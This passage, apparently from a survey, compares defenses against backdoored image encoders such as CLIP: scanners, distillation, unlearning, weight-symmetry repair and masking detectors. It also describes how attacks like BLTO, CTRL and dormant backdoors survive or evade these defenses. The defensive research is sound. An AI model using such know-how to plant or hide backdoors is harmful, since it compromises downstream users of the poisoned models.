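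How clearly CKA separates clean models from backdoored ones depends heavily on the layer. In CLIP's first layer, CKA was 0.891 for clean models and 0.863 for backdoored ones, but in the fourth layer it was 0.795 for clean models and 0.314 for backdoored ones. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists this sensitivity as a general weakness of encoder scanners, along with their need for access to the encoder's internals.

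Small changes can fool clean networks too, so a trigger that causes disagreement isn't necessarily a backdoor. Lie Detector therefore retrains each model briefly on 10% of the clean data, which is expected to weaken a backdoor, and flags the model only if the trigger's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points. For BadEncoder on CLIP, the search alone found every backdoored model but also flagged 20% of the clean ones. The extra check removed these false alarms without missing any backdoors.

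This check could also pass a model that has a durable backdoor. In Li and colleagues' retraining test, CTRL's success rate fell by at most 14.6 points. The test used labelled images, so the comparison isn't exact, but with a drop of that size Lie Detector would have classified the encoder as clean.

Wang and colleagues compared Lie Detector with DECREE and with SEER, a scanner that also uses CLIP's text side. They tested ten clean and ten backdoored CLIP models for each attack. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

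| Dataset and attack | DECREE | SEER | Lie Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101, patch | 87.0%, 20% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| Caltech101, blended picture | 82.5%, 25% | 97.5%, 0% | 97.5%, 0% |
| Caltech101, BadCLIP | 60.0%, 30% | 90.0%, 0% | 95.0%, 5% |
| ImageNet, patch | 72.5%, 10% | 95.0%, 0% | 95.0%, 0% |
| ImageNet, blended picture | 75.0%, 15% | 90.0%, 5% | 92.5%, 0% |
| ImageNet, BadCLIP | 45.0%, 20% | 87.5%, 10% | 90.0%, 5% |

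Lie Detector did much better than DECREE but only slightly better than SEER. Ten models can't produce a rate of 97.5%, so some of these figures are presumably averages over repeated runs. DECREE's false alarms are also puzzling, because Feng and colleagues had none on clean CLIP encoders. Wang and colleagues modified the older scanners, which may have affected the scanners' results.

The main obstacle for most users is getting the second model. Someone who downloads an encoder rarely has the original training data and can't ask another provider to repeat the training. The comparison could also fail if both providers scraped the same poisoned pictures, since the two models might then react similarly to the trigger.

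The low false-alarm rates are promising, but a test on ten clean models is too small to show that a scanner is ready to search a large collection. Even if none of the ten causes a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 26%. *EntropyScan* (2026) reports a larger and more informative test, though on complete vision-language models instead of encoders. Its scanner, which examines how a model spreads its attention over a picture, raised no false alarms on 96 clean models and detected 97.3% of 96 backdoored ones. The true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, if 1% of models had a backdoor, three out of four alarms could be wrong.

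## Copying an encoder's clean behaviour into a new one

Discarding a backdoored encoder also discards its expensive pretraining. Distillation may save some of it. The defender trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the suspect encoder, the teacher, on clean pictures. Saha and colleagues proposed this defense against their own patch attack. They expected that the student would not link the trigger to the target class, because it never sees the trigger.

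A backdoored teacher behaves almost like an encoder without a backdoor on clean pictures. The student is trained only to match the teacher on those pictures, so training does not reward reacting to the trigger. A student that starts without a backdoor should therefore not acquire one. This can fail if some of the pictures are not clean or if the student starts from weights that already contain the backdoor. It can also fail if the teacher uses the same features for the trigger and for ordinary objects, because copying the useful features then copies the backdoor too.

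### Matching neighbours instead of labels

In ordinary distillation, the student matches the teacher's class probabilities, which an encoder does not have. Saha and colleagues therefore used a method that Abbasi Koohpayegani, Tejankar and Pirsiavash (2020), in *CompRess*, had developed for compressing a large encoder into a small one. CompRess describes each picture by its similarity to a set of other pictures, the anchors. For picture $i$, the teacher's probability for anchor $j$ is

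$$p^i_j(t) = \frac{\exp(t_i \cdot t^a_j / \tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(t_i \cdot t^a_k / \tau)}$$

Here $t_i$ is the teacher's embedding of the picture, $t^a_j$ is its embedding of anchor $j$, and $n$ is the number of anchors. All embeddings have length 1, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The student produces its own probabilities $p^i_j(s)$ for the same anchors, and training lowers the difference between the two distributions:

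$$L = \sum_i \sum_j p^i_j(t)\,\log\frac{p^i_j(t)}{p^i_j(s)}$$

The temperature is low, usually 0.04, which makes the student's training depend mostly on each picture's closest neighbours. If three anchors have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their probabilities are about 92%, 8% and 0%. At a temperature of 1, they would be 39%, 35% and 26%.

Saha and colleagues chose the variant in which the student compares its own embedding with the teacher's embeddings of the anchors. When Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues compressed a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 on the full ImageNet, the student trained this way reached 62.6% accuracy with a linear probe. Students trained to predict the teacher's embeddings directly reached at most 58.2%.

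As a defense, Saha and colleagues distilled MoCo v2 encoders that they had backdoored by poisoning 1% of ImageNet-100. They trained the student on clean subsets of three sizes.

| Clean data for the student | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | Errors toward target, no trigger | Errors toward target, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 50.1% | 31.8% | 26.2 | 1,683.2 |
| 25% (about 32,000 pictures) | 44.6% | 42.0% | 34.5 | 37.9 |
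| 10% (about 13,000) | 38.3% | 35.7% | 40.5 | 44.8 |
| 5% (about 6,000) | 32.1% | 29.4% | 41.0 | 53.7 |

The attack success rate fell from 34.0% to about 1% in all three cases. Most of the remaining errors also occur without the trigger, so they are due more to a weaker encoder than to a surviving backdoor. With 25% clean data, the trigger lowered the student's accuracy by 2.6 points, compared with 2.9 points for a clean encoder.

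Copying an encoder's clean behaviour into a new one lowers clean accuracy. With 5% clean data, the student even classified fewer triggered pictures correctly than the backdoored encoder had. In the same set-up, PatchSearch kept clean accuracy at 49.4%, with 50 pictures misclassified as the target class. It used no trusted pictures, but it needs the pretraining data.

The table does not include an encoder trained from scratch on the clean subset alone. Such an encoder would have no backdoor, since it would have no contact with the trigger or the teacher. If it also reached 44.6% with 32,000 pictures, distillation would have contributed nothing. Neither Saha and colleagues nor Tejankar and colleagues, who reprint these results, include this comparison. The experiment therefore shows that the student is safe, but not that copying the teacher works better than training from scratch on the same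 pictures.

### What counts as a clean picture

A defender who downloads an encoder may not have pictures like the ones it was trained on. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether it is safe to distil a model using substitute data. They planted ten kinds of backdoor in supervised CIFAR-10 classifiers and distilled each classifier into a student. None of the backdoors reached the student when they used 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures. But three methods that don't use the original data each transferred between three and eight of the ten backdoors, with attack success rates above 90%.

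Two of these methods generate their own training pictures, typically by searching for ones on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ. The outputs of a student without a backdoor differ sharply from the teacher's when the trigger is present, so the search can rediscover the trigger. The third method cuts its training pictures out of a single unrelated image, and these also transferred backdoors even though they contain no trigger. At least for classifiers, then, the pictures need to be ordinary as well as free of the trigger to avoid transferring the backdoor.

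*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes an attack that backdoors a clean teacher's student by poisoning only the pictures used for distillation. A defender who scrapes new pictures to train the student could therefore introduce a new backdoor.

A trigger may also resemble something that clean pictures already contain. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tied backdoors in ImageNet classifiers to naturally common visual patterns. After distillation on clean pictures, an ordinary patch trigger's success rate fell from 99.1% to 0.1%, while these backdoors still succeeded about 95% to 99% of the time. The student was never trained on an altered picture, but it was trained many times on the teacher's response to the pattern. This attack changes training labels, so it doesn't apply directly to self-supervised encoders, but the argument for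 distilling them has the same weakness. It assumes that the student is never trained on the trigger, which is true only if the clean pictures contain nothing that the teacher treats as the trigger.

### Fresh or inherited weights

A student that starts from the suspect encoder's weights needs less training, but it starts with the backdoor. In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) compared this student with one that starts from random weights and with a "warm-up" student that first trains by contrastive learning on clean pictures. They used 5% of CIFAR-10 as clean data. Before distillation, they fine-tuned the teacher on the same pictures, which already removed much of the backdoor.

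The table gives averages over three downstream datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Encoder | BadEncoder | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 75.9%, 99.2% | 72.8%, 62.0% |
| Fine-tuned teacher | 68.0%, 21.6% | 69.8%, 13.9% |
| Student from backdoored weights | 69.5%, 27.5% | 70.7%, 9.3% |
| Student from random weights | 70.2%, 17.5% | 69.5%, 5.9% |
| Warm-up student | 68.8%, 15.3% | 70.2%, 8.9% |

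Against BadEncoder, the student with inherited weights had a stronger backdoor than its teacher, presumably because part of the original backdoor survived in those weights. The two students that started with fresh weights did better, as the argument implies. The paper's headline figures, a drop from 80.87% to 27.51%, partly obscure these results because the first figure averages both attacks, while the second matches only the BadEncoder result for the student with inherited weights.

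Some of the remaining success rate may not come from a backdoor, because Han and colleagues, like Jia and colleagues, include pictures of the target class when they calculate it. On SVHN, the warm-up student's success rate was 28.5%, below the 37.5% that Jia and colleagues measured for a clean encoder.

Han and colleagues recommend the warm-up student because it did best on average across four ways of preparing the teacher, but random weights worked about as well with the fine-tuned teacher. The warm-up mainly helped when the teacher was poor. With one poor teacher, a student with random weights reached 19.5% accuracy on traffic signs, while a warm-up student reached 55.6%. Much of the warm-up student's accuracy may come from the clean pictures, but Han and colleagues do not give its accuracy before distillation, so this experiment doesn't provide the missing comparison either.

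Small differences between these students also deserve little weight. Three pairs of accuracy and attack success rate each appear in tables for different students, identical to two decimal places, and copying errors seem more likely than coincidence.

*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) reverses the usual roles by using a clean model as the teacher to repair a student that starts from the poisoned weights. The defender must already have a clean model, and could often just use that model instead. *SSLDefender* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines distillation with unlearning and belongs with methods that retrain a compromised encoder.

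### MIMIC: choosing which layers to copy

*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from the same group, introduces a more elaborate method called MIMIC. Its student has the same architecture as the suspect encoder but starts from random weights. Before training the student, MIMIC estimates which of the teacher's layers hold the most useful knowledge.

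For this it uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X; Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

$H(X)$ is the uncertainty (entropy) of $X$, and $H(X \mid Z)$ is what remains once $Z$ is known. MIMIC runs clean pictures through the teacher and uses a small neural network to estimate the mutual information $m_l$ between the output of each layer $l$ and the final embedding. It then turns these values into weights:

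$$\beta_l = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\,\frac{m_l - \bar{m}}{\sigma(m)}$$

Here $\bar{m}$ and $\sigma(m)$ are the mean and standard deviation over the layers, and $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are constants. Suppose four layers have values of 1, 2, 3 and 6. With $\alpha_0 = 1$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.5$, their weights are about 0.47, 0.73, 1.00 and 1.80, so the student has to follow the last layer most closely.

Han and colleagues prove that the mutual information between a layer's output and the encoder's embedding never falls from one layer to the next. This holds for any network in which each layer sees only the previous layer's output, whether or not it has a backdoor, so it can't show where clean knowledge is separate from the backdoor. They also found that in one backdoored encoder, the mutual information rose with depth for clean pictures but stayed near zero for triggered ones. A simpler cause could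 be that BadEncoder gives triggered pictures nearly identical embeddings, and something that hardly varies cannot share much information with anything else.

The student then trains on three losses:

$$L = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

$L_0$ is the cosine distance between the teacher's and the student's embeddings of the same clean picture. $L_1$ is the ordinary contrastive loss on the student, which doesn't involve the teacher. Han and colleagues call these two together the clone loss. $L_2$, the attention loss, compares where in the picture each layer responds:

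$$L_2 = \sum_l \beta_l \left\| \frac{a_l}{\|a_l\|} - \frac{a'_l}{\|a'_l\|} \right\|, \qquad a_l = \sum_{c} |A^l_c|^p$$

$A^l_c$ is the feature map of channel $c$ in the teacher's layer $l$, and $a'_l$ is the student's version of $a_l$. Summing over the channels gives one map per layer, and the power $p$ controls how much strong responses stand out.

Han and colleagues tested MIMIC on BadEncoder and the patch attack, using encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 or STL-10, with three downstream datasets for each. They adapted seven other methods for comparison and gave every defense 2,000 clean pictures, which is 4% of CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning continues training on clean pictures, while fine-pruning and ANP remove suspicious neurons. NAD distils a fine-tuned teacher into the original backdoored network, and MEDIC clones the encoder into a fresh one. MOTH and an extension of DECREE search for a trigger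 and train the encoder to ignore it. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Defense | BadEncoder | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3%, 97.7% | 72.9%, 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 68.2%, 17.5% | 70.4%, 16.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 69.6%, 21.0% | 70.4%, 20.5% |
| NAD | 71.5%, 18.7% | 70.8%, 17.3% |
| ANP | 69.3%, 32.5% | 70.7%, 13.7% |
| MOTH | 59.2%, 24.6% | 63.2%, 19.3% |
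| DECREE, extended | 68.7%, 78.1% | 65.9%, 14.7% |
| MEDIC | 65.8%, 14.0% | 66.3%, 10.6% |
| MIMIC | 76.8%, 8.1% | 74.5%, 9.8% |

MIMIC and MEDIC, which both start with a new network, left the lowest attack success rates. Against BadEncoder, MIMIC reduced accuracy by 2 to 4 points on four of the five combinations of pretraining and downstream data. Accuracy appears unchanged overall because it rose by about 7 points on the fifth, which used SVHN. The losses are still much smaller than CompRess's with 5% clean data, although CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 are too different for a direct comparison.

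Users will often apply a defense like this to an encoder that has no backdoor, and the evidence for that case is weak. Han and colleagues report accuracies of 72.22%, 81.33% and 75.32% after applying MIMIC to clean encoders, exactly the same figures they report for encoders with BadEncoder's backdoor. Separate training runs are unlikely to match exactly on all three datasets, so the clean encoders' results may be missing.

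### A fresh student can still learn the backdoor

MIMIC's own ablation is the strongest evidence against the original argument. A student trained with only the clone loss started from random weights and saw only clean images, yet the attack still succeeded 69.0% of the time on traffic signs. Han and colleagues conclude that copying the complete embedding also copies some of the backdoor.

They do not explain how the backdoor gets through. One possibility is that the trigger, a plain white square, resembles the white backgrounds of some ordinary pictures, so the student is exposed to a weak form of the teacher's response to it. Embeddings also carry far more detail than class probabilities. Hong and colleagues distilled only class probabilities, which may be why none of their ten backdoors survived distillation on ordinary pictures.

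The attention loss and the layer weights reduced the success rate to 1.4%. The reason is unclear, since the attention maps come from the same backdoored teacher. Han and colleagues believe that these maps direct the student toward the features that matter in clean pictures. Alternatively, the extra losses may just make an exact match with the teacher's embedding less important. In their tests, larger values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ lowered the success rate, which fits both explanations.

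MIMIC still lowered the attack success rate when a quarter of the supposedly clean pictures were poisoned. Han and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that makes clean and triggered pictures similar in terms of mutual information. This attack succeeded only 33.3% of the time without a defense, and MIMIC reduced that to 11.9%. Because the attack was so weak, the result is little evidence of how well MIMIC would work against a stronger one.

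Attacks that tie the trigger to ordinary features are a harder test. In their earlier comparison, Han and colleagues also applied distillation to three newer attacks:

| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 44.1% | 9.7% |
| DRUPE | 76.7% | 11.4% |
| BLTO | 52.5% | 41.0% |

They attribute BLTO's persistence to the way it optimises its trigger, which mixes the trigger's features with those of ordinary pictures. A student that learns to recognise trucks therefore also learns most of the features the trigger relies on.

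If so, BLTO's trigger might also work on a clean encoder, because it would exploit features that any good encoder has. Han and colleagues do not report BLTO's success rate on a clean encoder. A rate near 41% would mean that distillation had removed everything the poisoning added and that the remaining weakness comes from ordinary training, whereas a rate near 10% would mean that the student had copied the backdoor from its teacher.

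## Retraining a compromised encoder to ignore the trigger

Instead of training a new student, a defender can keep training the suspect encoder until the trigger stops working. This preserves more of the original pretraining, but the starting weights contain the backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only clean images, while unlearning adds a trigger to some of the images and trains the encoder to ignore it. Unlearning usually requires the defender to recover the attacker's trigger first, though a few newer methods try to weaken the backdoor without this step.

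### Fine-tuning on clean pictures

Someone building a downstream classifier already has clean labelled pictures and could use them to train the whole network instead of just a linear layer. When Tejankar and colleagues did this, the trigger still made the network misclassify 686 pictures as the target class. They compare this with the network's 18 such errors on pictures without the trigger. A fairer comparison is the 27 errors that the trigger caused in a linear probe on an encoder without a backdoor.

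The backdoor survives because the labelled pictures don't contain the trigger. The training loss is the same whether or not the network reacts to the trigger, so training weakens that reaction only as a side effect of changing weights that the network also uses for ordinary features. The labelled set was also small, with about 13 pictures per class. A very high learning rate would change the weights more, but Tejankar and colleagues note that the network would then overfit the labelled pictures and forget its pretraining.

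A fine-tuned network also serves only one task. A user with five tasks would have to fine-tune and store five networks, and each might keep a different amount of the backdoor. Fine-tuning works better as an addition to other defenses. After PatchSearch and i-CutMix, it raised clean accuracy from 75.2% to 78.1%, with only 17 images misclassified as the target class.

Fine-tuning an encoder without labels, by continuing its self-supervised training on clean images, keeps it general, but the results vary widely. The teachers that Han and colleagues fine-tuned before distillation kept most of their accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues used fine-tuning as a baseline defense against BadEncoder on CIFAR-10, the attack's average success rate fell to 8.3%, but average accuracy also fell, from 76.9% to 51.9%. This loss suggests that their fine-tuning removed the backdoor along with much of what the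 encoder had learned in pretraining.

### Unlearning a recovered trigger

SSL-Cleanse, the cluster-based scanner described earlier, also has a mitigator that uses the triggers its detector recovers. Zheng and colleagues make two copies of the encoder, a frozen copy $f$ and a trainable copy $f'$. They alter each clean picture $x$ at random to get two views. The frozen copy embeds the first view, $x_1$. The trainable copy embeds the second, $\hat{x}_2$, which carries a recovered trigger $t$ half the time. Training pulls the two embeddings together:

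$$L = -\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_1),\, f'(\hat{x}_2)\big)$$

Suppose the picture shows a cat and the trigger moves pictures toward airplanes. The frozen copy still has the backdoor, but it only receives the clean view, so it produces an ordinary cat embedding. The trainable copy at first gives the triggered cat an airplane embedding, and training moves that embedding back toward the cat embedding. The other half of the time, both views are clean, which preserves the encoder's ordinary behaviour. The trigger never comes from the picture's own cluster, since a trigger that moves pictures toward airplanes does little to a picture of an airplane.

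Unlike a distilled student, the trainable copy therefore gets direct training on how to treat the trigger.

The ranges in the table cover BYOL, SimCLR and MoCo v2.

| Pretraining data and attack | Success rate before | Success rate after | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch attack | 38.0–48.3% | 0.6–1.1% | 0.9–1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10, CTRL | 60.5–81.8% | 1.2–2.0% | 0.6–1.4 points |
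| ImageNet-100, patch attack | 31.9–35.1% | 0.1–0.6% | 0.3–1.6 points |
| ImageNet-100, CTRL | 35.7–45.1% | 0.2–0.4% | 0.7–1.9 points |

Over all twelve combinations, mitigation reduced the average attack success rate from about 48% to 0.8%. The paper's headline figure of 0.3% matches the ImageNet-100 average. Unlike a fine-tuned network, the repaired encoder can be used for several tasks. With one CIFAR-10 encoder, the success rate fell from 36.6% to 1.8% on STL-10, where accuracy dropped by 2.5 points, and from 38.3% to 1.0% on traffic signs, where accuracy dropped by 1.0 point. On ImageNet-100, the scan took about 20 minutes and the repair about 7.

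The mitigator can unlearn a trigger only if the detector finds it. The detector's published accuracy figures imply that it missed 150 of the 600 backdoored encoders. If the missed backdoors were as strong as the others, the average attack success rate after scanning and repairing the whole collection would be about 12.5%, not 0.8%.

### Adding a teacher to protect accuracy

SSLDefender, by Zhang and colleagues, looks for a trigger that works on the whole encoder, so it doesn't need clusters. Like DECREE, it searches for a pattern that gives unrelated pictures similar embeddings. It produces this pattern with several small generator networks and uses mutual information to help them cover a range of possible triggers.

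The unlearning step starts a student from the backdoored weights. A copy of the encoder, fine-tuned on clean pictures, acts as the teacher. The student's loss has two terms:

$$L = \alpha\, W(S_{\text{clean}}, S_{\text{trigger}}) + \beta\, W(S_{\text{clean}}, T_{\text{clean}})$$

$S_{\text{clean}}$ and $S_{\text{trigger}}$ are the student's embeddings of the pictures without and with the recovered trigger, and $T_{\text{clean}}$ are the teacher's embeddings of the clean pictures. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two terms. $W$, the sliced Wasserstein distance, measures how differently two groups of embeddings are spread out. An ablation with BadEncoder and SimCLR on CIFAR-10 shows what each term contributes:

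| Terms used | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 81.0% | 98.9% |
| Trigger term only | 73.5% | 0.9% |
| Teacher term only | 79.1% | 65.3% |
| Both | 81.2% | 0.6% |

Training with the teacher term alone is distillation on clean images, starting from the inherited weights, and it leaves most of the backdoor in place. The trigger term removes the backdoor but lowers accuracy by 7 points, which adding the teacher term restores.

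One weakness is that $W$ compares groups of pictures, not individual pictures. It projects the embeddings onto many directions, sorts the values along each direction, and compares values of equal rank. If three clean pictures have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the same pictures with the trigger have 3, 1 and 2, the distance is zero even though every picture's value has changed. The encoder could therefore make this term small by scattering triggered pictures over all the classes, which would lower the attack success rate without restoring the right answers. Accuracy on triggered pictures would reveal this, but Zhang and colleagues' tables give only clean accuracy and attack success.

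With 5% of the clean data, SSLDefender reduced BadEncoder's success rate from at least 94.6% to 0.2–4.8% across three training methods and three datasets. It reduced the patch attack's success rate from 22.1–37.0% to 2.1–8.2%, and that of a spread trigger on CIFAR-10 from 89.8% to 0.6%. The drop in accuracy was usually a few points, but reached 10.4 points for CorruptEncoder with MoCo.

The clean pictures should resemble the pretraining data. For the patch attack on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate after repair was 2.1% when Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 pictures, but 11.8% to 18.5% when they used pictures from other datasets. The paper's accuracy figures also call for some caution, because its comparison of four architectures gives exactly the same accuracies for all four attacks, which looks like a copying error.

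### What happens if the trigger is wrong

Zhang and colleagues also tried unlearning with patterns other than the recovered trigger. Three random patterns of similar structure lowered BadEncoder's success rate from 99.0% to 41.4%, 51.3% and 77.4%, while the recovered trigger lowered it to 1.9%. In a separate test, unlearning with a trigger from DECREE's search left a success rate of 35.2%. DECREE is designed only to detect whether a small collapsing pattern exists, so the pattern it finds may be too rough a copy of the real trigger for unlearning.

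A defender would struggle to notice such a failure. After unlearning, the encoder ignores the recovered trigger, so it passes any test that uses that trigger. To see that the backdoor still works, the defender would have to test with the attacker's own trigger, which they don't have.

Independent tests of SSL-Cleanse are more encouraging. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran it on encoders backdoored with BadEncoder. One had been pretrained on CIFAR-10 but had a traffic sign as its target. The unlearning reduced the attack's success rate from 98.8% to 1.2%, even though CIFAR-10 has no traffic sign class for a recovered trigger to point to. Perhaps unlearning a related trigger was enough, or perhaps much of the reduction came from the extra training on clean pictures, as can happen with BadEncoder. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points, much more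 than in Zheng and colleagues' own tests.

Another option is to try several candidate triggers. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which deals with labelled classifiers, unlearns each candidate in turn and keeps the one whose removal makes the attack fail. If the trigger is spread across the whole image, the method fine-tunes on clean data instead.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A method published in 2025 avoids the recovery problem by having the defender plant another backdoor. The defender chooses a trigger and a target class and trains the encoder so that pictures with this trigger get embeddings like those of the target class, much as BadEncoder does. The defender then trains the encoder further to move these embeddings away from the target class and back toward those of the same pictures without the trigger. In both stages, another loss term keeps the embeddings of clean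 pictures in place.

The idea came from an experiment with an encoder that had ten backdoors, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Unlearning any one of the triggers greatly weakened the other nine. It also made the smallest pattern that could collapse the embeddings, which is what DECREE measures, several times larger. Unlearning therefore seems to make an encoder less sensitive to small, dominant patterns in general.

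Using 10% of the training data, the method lowered the average success rate of four attacks on CIFAR-10 from 68.9% to 9.1%, while accuracy fell by 1.7 points. That rate counts images that already belong to the target class, so 9.1% is about chance. On ImageNet-100, the average success rate fell from 46.1% to below 2%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. The method needed only 1% of the data against BadEncoder.

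This seems to conflict with SSLDefender's result that unlearning a random pattern leaves much of the backdoor. An encoder probably already mostly ignores a random pattern, so training it to ignore that pattern changes little. Planting a backdoor first gives the encoder a strong reaction to unlearn, and the attacker's trigger may depend on some of the same weights. If so, an attacker could try to make the original backdoor use different weights, but the method's developers did not test it against adaptive attacks.

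*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) also strengthens a backdoor to remove it. It trains the backdoored model further on triggered data, records how the weights change, and subtracts that change from the original weights. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) instead draws triggers from a distribution and trains a model to give the same predictions and embeddings with and without them. This method doesn't depend on a single guess at the trigger, but it requires labelled data, and the defender has to choose a distribution that resembles the attacker's trigger.

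### Rearranging the weights

Peng and colleagues propose a method that uses no trigger. It relies on a symmetry of neural networks. If two neurons in a layer swap places along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the network computes the same function with its weights in a different order.

The defender makes a copy of the suspect encoder and reorders its neurons so that their activations on clean pictures match those of the original as poorly as possible. Both networks still have the backdoor. The defender then connects their weights, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, by a curve:

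$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_M + t^2\,\theta_B$$

Each value of $t$ between 0 and 1 gives a complete network. Training adjusts only the middle weights $\theta_M$, using clean images and the encoder's original loss, so that the networks along the curve work well on clean images.

Suppose one neuron in the original detects wheels and another detects the trigger, and the copy swaps their positions. A network partway along the curve mixes the two detectors in both positions. Training on clean pictures can restore the wheel detector, because wheels help match views, but nothing in the training restores the trigger detector.

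Mixing the weights also harms clean accuracy. The defender therefore takes a network from the curve, reorders its neurons to match the original network again, and trains a second curve between the two networks. A network from this second curve is the starting point for another round. For encoders, Peng and colleagues use two rounds and take the network at $t = 0.25$ each time, where the original weights contribute 56%, the middle weights 38% and the other endpoint 6%.

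They prove that the first reordering raises an upper limit on the loss along the curve. A higher limit allows a high loss on triggered pictures but doesn't guarantee one, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental. The experiments used 5% of the clean training data. The next table compares the method with SSL-Cleanse and with mode connectivity repair (MCR), an older method that draws a curve between a backdoored network and a slightly fine-tuned version of it, without reordering. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate. The BadEncoder encoders were pretrained on CIFAR-10.

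| Attack and test data | No defense | MCR | SSL-Cleanse | Weight symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, STL-10 | 76.7%, 99.7% | 74.9%, 7.9% | 70.5%, 2.4% | 71.1%, 4.4% |
| BadEncoder, GTSRB | 81.1%, 98.8% | 75.5%, 0.5% | 75.5%, 1.2% | 77.6%, 1.7% |
| BadEncoder, SVHN | 63.1%, 98.7% | 57.4%, 65.6% | 61.0%, 8.0% | 64.1%, 10.3% |
| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | 84.7%, 93.8% | 81.5%, 44.6% | 80.1%, 3.0% | 82.3%, 4.0% |
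| CTRL, ImageNet-100 | 43.7%, 42.5% | 42.4%, 34.2% | 41.2%, 1.9% | 41.8%, 0.2% |

MCR fails against CTRL, which suggests that the reordering matters. Weight symmetry removes about as much of the backdoor as SSL-Cleanse and keeps slightly more accuracy in every row.

The method doesn't check whether an encoder has a backdoor, so a cautious user would also apply it to clean encoders, where it lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 6.9 points. SSL-Cleanse lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 7.7 points on the same encoders, although its detector should have found no backdoor to remove. Either the detector flagged clean encoders by mistake, or Peng and colleagues applied the unlearning step regardless of its output. If they did the latter, the SSL-Cleanse results in the table don't account for backdoors that the detector would miss.

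The defender also needs suitable data and must know the original training method. CLIP's training data is not public, so Peng and colleagues used about 120,000 captioned pictures from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. BadEncoder's success rate on STL-10, measured with a linear probe, fell from 99.3% to 0.7%. But CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.0% to 41.6% when it classified pictures by comparing them with captions. Accuracy on VOC 2007, whose pictures are more like those in MS-COCO, rose from 71.2% to 75.1%.

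Peng and colleagues also designed an attack on their own method. The attacker trains a curve between the backdoored encoder and a reordered copy, using both clean and triggered pictures, so that the backdoor works at every point on the curve. The defense still reduced the attack's success rate to between 1.9% and 6.1%. The defender's reordering may differ from the attacker's, and training on clean pictures can move the new curve away from the one the attacker prepared.

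### Removed or only suppressed

A success rate of 1% shows that the attacker's trigger no longer works in the form tested. The encoder may still retain much of what it learned about the trigger, and a stronger trigger or further training could bring the backdoor back. A thorough test of a repaired encoder should include stronger triggers, which made CTRL much more effective.

Work on labelled classifiers shows that a backdoor can lie dormant. In the attack from *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), some of the training data acts as camouflage that suppresses the backdoor. The backdoor becomes active when the model's owner later "unlearns" this data, which means removing its influence on the model, for example after a deletion request, and not training the model to ignore a trigger. Retraining on clean labelled pictures also activated the dormant backdoor that Jin and colleagues planted.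 In both cases, the attacker designed the backdoor to return, so these results don't show that a backdoor would return after SSL-Cleanse or SSLDefender.

*LoRA as Oracle* gives more direct evidence that removal can be unstable. Its method worked on most triggers, but removal never fully stabilized for one hard-to-see trigger that covered the whole image.

Researchers who have the attacker's trigger could test for a remaining backdoor by training the repaired encoder and a clean one on the same small set of poisoned images. If the repaired encoder learns the backdoor much faster, its weights probably kept part of it. Researchers could also fine-tune the repaired encoder on ordinary downstream data, as many users will, and measure the attack's success rate again.

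## Flagging triggered inputs by masking the image

A user may not trust a repaired encoder, or may only have access to the encoder through a web service and so cannot retrain it. They can keep using the suspect encoder but test every picture before relying on its embedding. Two detectors do this by covering parts of the picture and checking how the embedding changes.

The premise is that an active trigger determines almost the whole embedding, so masking other parts of the image changes the embedding little. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger, the encoder responds to the ordinary content again and the embedding changes abruptly. A clean image's embedding depends on many features, so it should change gradually as they are masked.

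### Covering the picture bit by bit

BackdoorIDS, which Huang and colleagues published in March 2026, needs only the encoder and the image being tested. It divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid and covers the 256 cells one after another in random order, keeping earlier cells covered. The encoder produces an embedding after each step. BackdoorIDS uses only the first three quarters of these embeddings, because even a clean image's embedding changes sharply when little of the image is left visible.

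The random order covers the trigger at about the same rate as the rest of the image. In a 32-by-32-pixel picture, BadEncoder's 10-by-10-pixel trigger fills 25 cells, and about half are still visible when half the picture is masked. The trigger therefore fades gradually, and any jump must come from the encoder's response to it. Huang and colleagues observe that the trigger stops working when the masks cover almost half of it.

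To decide what counts as a jump, BackdoorIDS measures how close together the first five embeddings are. It averages the distances between all pairs and multiplies the result by a constant $s$:

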